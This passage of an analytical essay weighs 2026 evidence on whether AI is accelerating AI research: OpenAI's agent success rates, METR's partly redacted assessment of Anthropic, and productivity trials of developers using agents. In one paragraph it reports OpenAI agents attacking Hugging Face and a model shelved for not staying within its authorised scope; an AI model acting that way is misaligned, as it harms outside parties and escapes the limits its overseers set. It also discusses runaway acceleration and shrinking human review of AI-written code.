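The nine-hour and six-hour figures follow from Naam's ratios, and no one measured either on METR's tasks. The ratio for OpenAI doubled between his two essays almost entirely because the benchmark estimate rose, and that estimate comes from a rule of thumb fitted to earlier models.

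The increase from 15 minutes to 16 doesn't show a trend, because OpenAI had changed its method and Naam had added his adjustments. He bases his claim about growth on the November series. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. It also doesn't show that Google's agents are worse than OpenAI's, because the two companies' researchers may delegate different work and only the OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustments.

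### How success can double while the 80% horizon barely moves

OpenAI's headline and Naam's complaint are both consistent with the same four published percentages. This is easiest to see from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

In March the odds of success were 23 to 77, or 0.30, on two-to-four-hour tasks and 0.15 on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so doubling the length halved the odds. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length reduced them by only 37%. If each pattern also holds for shorter tasks, halving the length would have doubled the odds in March but multiplied them by only about 1.6 in October. The rows marked "illustrative" come from this assumption, not from OpenAI.

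| Human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 hours (published) | 13% | 35% |
| 2 to 4 hours (published) | 23% | 46% |
| 1 to 2 hours (illustrative) | 37% | 57% |
| 30 to 60 minutes (illustrative) | 54% | 68% |
| 15 to 30 minutes (illustrative) | 70% | 77% |
| 7.5 to 15 minutes (illustrative) | 83% | 84% |

The gains are large at the top of the table and very small at the bottom. On these curves, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would take 19 months to double it. Agents are therefore improving quickly as help with half-day tasks, but their work on short tasks still needs checking almost as much as before.

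The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the inputs because they lie far from the published data. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, the horizon would be about nine minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. The curves fit the only available short-task figure, Naam's 86% for tasks under 15 minutes, reasonably well. But they include none of his adjustments, so their 16-minute estimate matches his by coincidence.

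Short tasks can fail for reasons that a better model wouldn't fix. A researcher might ask an agent to restart the run that crashed overnight when two runs crashed, or the agent might lack permission to restart either. A tool may be broken, or only a colleague may remember the reason for an odd setting. It is sensible for an agent to ask which run to restart, but that still means it needed help.

Suppose such obstacles spoil 14% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes and 21% of those between 15 and 30 minutes, because longer tasks give more chances for something to be missing. Even an agent that never made a mistake would then have a success rate below 80% on tasks longer than about 15 minutes. Agents' results on longer tasks could keep improving until they reached a similar limit.

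This works only if obstacles spoil a larger share of longer tasks. If they spoiled 15% of tasks at every length, an agent would need 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would be much shorter, but would still double whenever the agent became able to handle tasks twice as long.

### Checking Naam's adjustments

Naam's allowance for ambiguous requests and broken tools is meant to remove these failures. He says uncertainty about the size of the allowance does not change his overall conclusions much. The illustrative October curve gives a rough check. If nobody could have completed 10% of the tasks as given, an agent that succeeded on 72% of all tasks succeeded on 80% of the feasible ones. The next table applies the same correction for other shares of impossible tasks and compares the results with the nine hours implied by Naam's ratio.

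| Share of tasks that were impossible as given | 80% horizon on the rest | Ratio to 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 5% | 23 minutes | 23 |
| 10% | 32 minutes | 17 |
| 20% | 56 minutes | 10 |

The success curve is so flat that a small correction changes the horizon a lot. But even if a fifth of the tasks had been impossible, the horizon would still be under an hour. Naam is right that no plausible correction of this kind brings the company records up to nine hours.

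A larger correction may be needed because METR's testers were new to the projects, and Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, a task it puts at 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 could then shrink to about three and four.

Combining this with a generous allowance for impossible tasks could close the gap. But ten is the upper end of the range and 20% is only an illustration, so a gap of several times is more likely to remain, roughly as Lee's description of workplace tasks suggests.

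Neither correction explains a widening gap, because a constant factor affects every month equally. But Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold in the seven months from March to October. Over the same period, on the illustrative curves, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and its 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. Most of the widening therefore appears at 80%, where the result is most sensitive to a few percentage points and to how the classifier treats ambiguous requests. Naam has a strong case that benchmarks overstate how long agents can work unaided in a real company. His case that real progress is much slower than benchmark progress holds for work that needs 80% success, but is much less convincing at 50%.

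OpenAI also measures itself, and it has an interest in showing both that its products work and that people remain in control. Its data include many unflattering results, such as the 25% on serving code, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. Honest errors in the classifier would be harder to notice. If OpenAI changed the classifier between the two posts, September's rates and November's aren't directly comparable. The March-to-October comparison is safer because both months' rates come from the November update.

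### Replies to Naam

Naam grants that *AI 2027* partly anticipated his objection by saying that benchmark times might differ significantly from times in real work. *AI 2040*, a related project, nevertheless maintains that events are following *AI 2027* more closely than expected. Naam disputes this, citing OpenAI's records.

In November, Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's September essay, described the wider debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on Noahpinion. Smith reports that the writer Theo Jaffee agrees with Naam that OpenAI's data show agents failing to fully automate even small research tasks. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical of runaway progress, but their reason is that each further gain in capability has cost more than the last. On the other side, Smith cites METR's inspection of Anthropic, which attributes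 most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against extrapolating from today's failures. He says AI research resembles mathematics because developers can check many of the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. In mathematics, models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. If research skills improve in the same way, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October is weak evidence of what models will be able to do the following year.

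OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work supports this only in part. It is easy to check whether serving code runs, yet agents wrote it successfully only a quarter of the time, so easy checking has not been enough so far. Patel could reply that developers haven't yet trained models on that work as intensively as on mathematics. How much more training would help also depends on how many of the failures come from the agents. It may teach a model to write serving code, but when a researcher's request is unclear, the model would still need to ask what the researcher meant.

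Smith is agnostic about whether there will be a runaway acceleration. He doubts the answer matters much, because he thinks steady progress at the present rate would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

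## The outside inspection of Anthropic, and models the public cannot use

Anthropic let outsiders examine its data, whereas OpenAI compiled and graded its own records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

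This is the best outside evidence for Amodei's September claim that AI was advancing "drastically faster". But it covers only one company, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public.

### What METR examined

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

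Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

Midway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

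### How METR arrives at 1.9

Anthropic keeps the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates the method with invented numbers. If the index had risen by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 30 points a year since, the pace would have doubled. On the same 15-point baseline, METR's estimate would be 28.5 points a year, with a confidence interval of 22.5 to 42.

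The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

A ratio of two growth rates is sensitive to errors near the date where one period ends and the next begins. The columns in the next table, which again uses invented scores, differ only by three points in the score for October 2025.

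| | Original scores | October 2025 score corrected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 100 | 100 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 133 |
| October 2026 | 158.5 | 158.5 |
| Points a year before October 2025 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Points a year after October 2025 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The correction makes the earlier growth faster and the later growth slower, so it affects the ratio twice. METR had more than three scores, so one bad score would matter less. But if Anthropic had underestimated several of its models around that date, the effect could be this large.

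METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would partly explain the 1.9. Public results give this some support. Epoch's index shows no doubling for the best public models after October 2025, and OpenAI's own index suggests at most a modest acceleration. If Anthropic started behind its competitors and caught up, its rate would have risen by more than theirs, so a doubling at Anthropic doesn't imply a doubling across the industry.

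Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers only tasks that software or a language model can grade, and that METR thinks progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer questions that can distinguish the newest models.

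Some errors could run in the other direction. METR saw signs that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered to its findings.

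Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

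His reason is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's pace could help its competitors do the same. But the redactions leave readers with a published estimate that could be as low as 1.1 and METR's assurance that unpublished evidence supports a figure nearer two. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Members of the team also disagreed, and only "most" of those who worked on the project favoured a doubling.

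METR's change of mind is one reason to take the assurance seriously. It had thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on growing computing power.

### Anthropic's own estimates before November

Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in its August Risk Report, a document on the dangers of its models. The company said there that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

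| Source | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, public version, August | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's document on the model Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document on the model Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

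These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but the change between August and November was mostly one of emphasis. A central estimate just below two can be reported as "not yet by a factor of 2" or as "about twice", and METR thought the second would have told readers more. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

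METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, sets a threshold there. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

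The published figures are too uncertain to settle this. METR's interval includes values well below two, and its baseline may be the wrong one. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the fastest sustained rate was higher than the average METR used, and the ratio relevant to the threshold would be below 1.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

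### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic has published two other measures of automation. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

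Neither share measures how much faster the research goes. Suppose a researcher spends a third of her time writing code, and Claude does 80% of that coding without taking any of her time. She saves 27% of her time and gets through the same work about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led the work, which weakens the 26% figure. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's.

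Even if the ratings are rough, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is a large change in how Anthropic works. It also fits METR's finding that AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time.

Anthropic's code output has also grown, roughly eightfold. METR researcher Thomas Kwa infers from this that AI has plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, though others at METR disagree. One commenter on his post considered an extreme case in which half of a researcher's work is not coding and nothing can substitute for it. Even if coding took no time, the researcher's output could then at most double, and she would have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of it has little value. As an example of the second possibility, another commenter said that his team now tests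 more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

### Why METR credits AI

METR first ruled out training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Anthropic had been increasing training compute throughout the earlier period, so compute would have had to grow faster than before to raise the rate of progress. METR saw the figures and is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration.

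METR's positive evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration includes the interviews, in which researchers described large gains from AI assistance, and material that Anthropic redacted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

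People still direct the work. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" to METR.

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

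Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes a test program in an hour instead of 12 may still wait two days for the experiment to run. She may also spend the saved time on experiments she would previously have judged not worth the trouble.

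In May, METR (2026) raised similar concerns about an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. That survey had supported the conclusion that AI was not close to automating research, so METR has rejected weak survey evidence for slow progress as well as for fast progress.

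### Why a doubling might need researchers ten times as fast

Cotra takes the twelvefold claim more seriously because she reaches a similar number by a different method. She starts from the doubling and works backwards to what it would require of researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its developer uses that compute, which improves with better algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms had each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. The required speedup would be smaller if algorithms had contributed more than compute to begin with. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup.

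Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't change, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, she allows for discoveries getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the same uplift would no longer be enough after several months. She concludes that AI might now have to speed up labour about tenfold, so that researchers do ten days of work in one.

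She calls the figure very uncertain. Its agreement with the polls adds little support, because METR's reasons for distrusting the polls still apply and her result changes a lot with her assumptions, especially the one about experiment compute.

### How much is due to computing power for experiments

Besides training compute, AI developers need computing power to try out ideas on smaller models before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for these experiments.

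He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and each additional chip becomes more valuable. If chips still cost the same, the best response in this model is to triple experiment compute too. Progress then triples, with labour contributing 55% of the increase and compute 45% (measured in logarithms, since the two multiply). Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with 20% left for other causes.

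Some of METR's interviews are consistent with this. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas", and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks.

The main weakness of the argument, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is its assumption that the cost per chip stays the same as Anthropic uses more chips for experiments. Anthropic has to buy those chips or take them from training and customers. If each doubling of experiment compute raised the cost of the next chip about 2.5 times, Anthropic would increase its experiment compute much less, and AI would account for about 80% of the combined effect. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. He also argues that if researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other, as the interviews suggest, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling.

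METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may partly measure different things. If Anthropic tripled its experiment compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, the extra progress would not have happened without AI, and one could reasonably credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli instead divides the credit between the two inputs. His approach is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to restrict experiment compute, while crediting AI with all the extra progress is more useful to someone asking how different the year would have been without AI assistants. But if Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway because its revenue was growing, METR's estimate is too high.

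This dispute also affects Cotra's estimate. In her model, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour only because experiment compute stays the same. If compute triples too, three times as much labour is enough. The doubling METR found could therefore have happened even if researchers are far less than ten times as fast.

The economists Garicano and Imas are sceptical because each further gain costs more than the last. That is consistent with a doubled pace, since a company can move twice as fast for a while by spending several times as much. But the pace then depends on whether the company's spending can keep growing.

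### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. The pace keeps rising only if each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

If a new model makes researchers twice as productive, and labour and experiment compute matter equally, research goes √2 (about 1.4) times as fast when compute is fixed. The next question is how much work the following improvement takes.

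| Work needed for the next improvement | Time it takes, compute fixed | Time it takes, compute also doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 85% as long | 60% as long |
| 1.8 times as much | 127% as long | 90% as long |

If compute stays fixed, progress speeds up in the first case and slows in the second, even though AI makes researchers equally productive in both. If the company also doubles its experiment compute, progress speeds up in both cases, but the company has to pay for another doubling each time to keep speeding up. So a doubled pace over the past year is consistent with either a runaway acceleration or one that fades when money or chips run short.

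Cotra fears the first outcome. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate again. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the details, which are the evidence that could best distinguish the two outcomes.

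### Released models and internal models

METR had access to scores for three recent Anthropic models that the public couldn't use, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

Released models show a developer's progress only after a delay. A constant delay shifts the trend to a later date without changing its slope. If the delay grows, though, the developer's progress will look slower than it is. Suppose a developer's internal models have been improving by 28.5 points a year for some time, up from 15 earlier, and releases used to follow two months after training.

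| Delay at the end of the year | Progress visible in that year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 28.5 points | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | 23.8 points | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 19 points | 1.3 times |
| None, because the chart adds the newest internal model | 33.3 points | 2.2 times |

The last row shows a problem with using internal data. If a chart dates older models by their release but the newest one by the end of its training, it fits 14 months of progress into 12. This can exaggerate an acceleration, but not enough to create a doubling. If progress were constant at 15 points a year, it would appear to accelerate by a factor of only 1.2.

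In 2026 safety concerns disrupted both training and releases. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

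A pause in training can slow the improvement of models, while shelving a release only keeps the public from using a model that already exists. The developer's own staff may still be able to use it. A gap between releases is therefore not evidence of either a slowdown in capability or hidden progress.

Anthropic's internal models can't show that Zuckerberg was wrong in July, because Model 2 finished training in the month of his town hall and the other two came later. METR's estimate also compares the year after October 2025 with the period before it, so it could be correct even if the pace had not changed during the four months he was talking about.

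## Experiments and field studies of people working with agents

Staff polls like Anthropic's are weak evidence because people judge their own productivity badly, as METR showed in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Random assignment makes the tasks done with and without AI about equally hard on average, so a difference in completion time should come from the AI.

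Dubach reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had reduced their time by 20%.

These results cover 246 tasks and the tools of early 2025. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that models had since become much more capable. The participant had also kept tasks out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so even this trial may have missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

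### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial and group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
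| February to June 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results show that AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up. A 5% slowdown would fit both of the first two intervals, but that would be an unlikely coincidence. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

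METR's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

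Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her five hours by hand. An agent cuts four of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves her 32% of her time. If she submits only one of those four to the trial, along with the other six, the trial measures a saving of 11%. Suppose a better agent then cuts six of the tasks to one hour each. Her true saving rises to 48%, but if she withholds all six, the trial measures no saving. If developers withhold more tasks as agents improve, a series of such trials could therefore show progress slowing when it hasn't.

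Running several agents at once also made it hard for developers to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was busy.

Surveys avoid the refusals but bring back the problem of self-assessment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. It asked about value because speed alone can mislead. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard she would never have built by hand, and the hours "saved" exceed what it is worth to her. According to a summary by clawdbytes (2026), the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, compared with about 1.3 times recalled for March 2025. However, METR's first trial, which was under way that month, measured a slowdown. Although the survey asked different people a different question, their memory of a gain in March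 2025 is a reason to distrust the reported rise.

METR (2026) also estimated time savings for seven of its own staff from records of what agents had done for them. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who made them considers them a soft upper bound, because people who do some tasks ten times as fast don't produce ten times the value.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

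Records of everyone's work at a company don't depend on volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The chief measured this by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

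The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached that level in the tenth month.

That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. Developers began using AI in different months. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while Ben, who doesn't use it, goes from 20 to 22. Ana's output is 1.5 times what it was and Ben's is 1.1 times, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

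By the main estimate, developers using AI at April 2026 levels produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all months since adoption, it is 42% in the simplest model but 14% to 18% in two models that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI. Those two models treat the company's surge in early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI, so they may understate an effect that grows with use. All of these estimates could also be wrong if developers changed their habits in other ways in the month they started using AI.

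The researchers found little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this one encourages. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on it and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Even this company needed ten months, whereas Meta had moved thousands of people into new jobs only weeks before Zuckerberg said he was disappointed.

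### From written code to used software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of software development. They combined Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers with the developers' public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI adopter with someone who had been about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would have been unreliable, since many of those may be using AI privately.

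People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with someone active on the same date, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

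| Measure of output | With all three generations, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If an engineer wants to let customers download their invoices, an agent can write the code in minutes, perhaps at far greater length than she would have. The biggest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, occurs at this stage, before anyone else has seen the work. Customers probably lose little from this drop, because more lines of code don't mean more features.

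At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

Once merged, the invoice feature waits for a release. The gain falls from 150% in pull requests to 30% in releases, and this drop matters more because customers can't use unreleased code. But part of the drop may come from counting releases rather than the features in them. A team that releases every fortnight can put twice as many features into each release without releasing more often.

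Customers may also ignore the feature. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe how much customers used individual features, so they examined new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four.

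Other estimates for the early stages are much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. They published their data in January 2026, so the estimates reflect earlier tools.

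### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do at each stage. In their model, each stage combines what AI has produced with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage in which both count equally, that gives:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the material arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. Output can't double unless H rises by nearly 60%, however large A becomes.

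Code review is an obvious place for such a bottleneck. At the company with the target, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers' time ran short, but the company kept merging by checking less, and its output still doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

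Many open-source projects skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap between pull requests with and without signs of AI use in AI developers' public repositories: people reviewed about 80% of those without such signs and typically eight percentage points fewer of those with them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. If review is often absent in public projects, it can't be the main reason releases there have risen so little. People also have to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and judge when a program is ready.

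The extra output may be worth less than the old. A growing share of new apps in the app stores fails to find even a modest audience, which gives this some support. The company's engineers added features rather than trivial changes, which suggests the opposite, but the researchers had no measure of what those features were worth. The company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

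New apps may have few users because they offer little value or because people take time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues say their data can't tell the two apart. Delay certainly matters inside the company, where the gain from AI was about 1.5 times after three months of use and 2 times after nine. If delay also explains the low use in the app stores, use should catch up as the apps of 2025 and 2026 age.

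Agents' mistakes could also offset the gain, but the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. It merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, down from 91%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. AI-written pull requests needed no more rounds of revision than others. These measures are coarse, particularly when fewer people are checking. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers can't tell how many of the fixes were for bugs that agents had introduced.

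A direct test late in the year was less favourable to agents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

In many workplaces, the need to correct agents' work and the shortage of human attention are probably the same problem, because checking that work takes up the time of the people who are already the bottleneck. Better agents would ease the problem only if people could safely check their work less.

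### How long people leave agents alone

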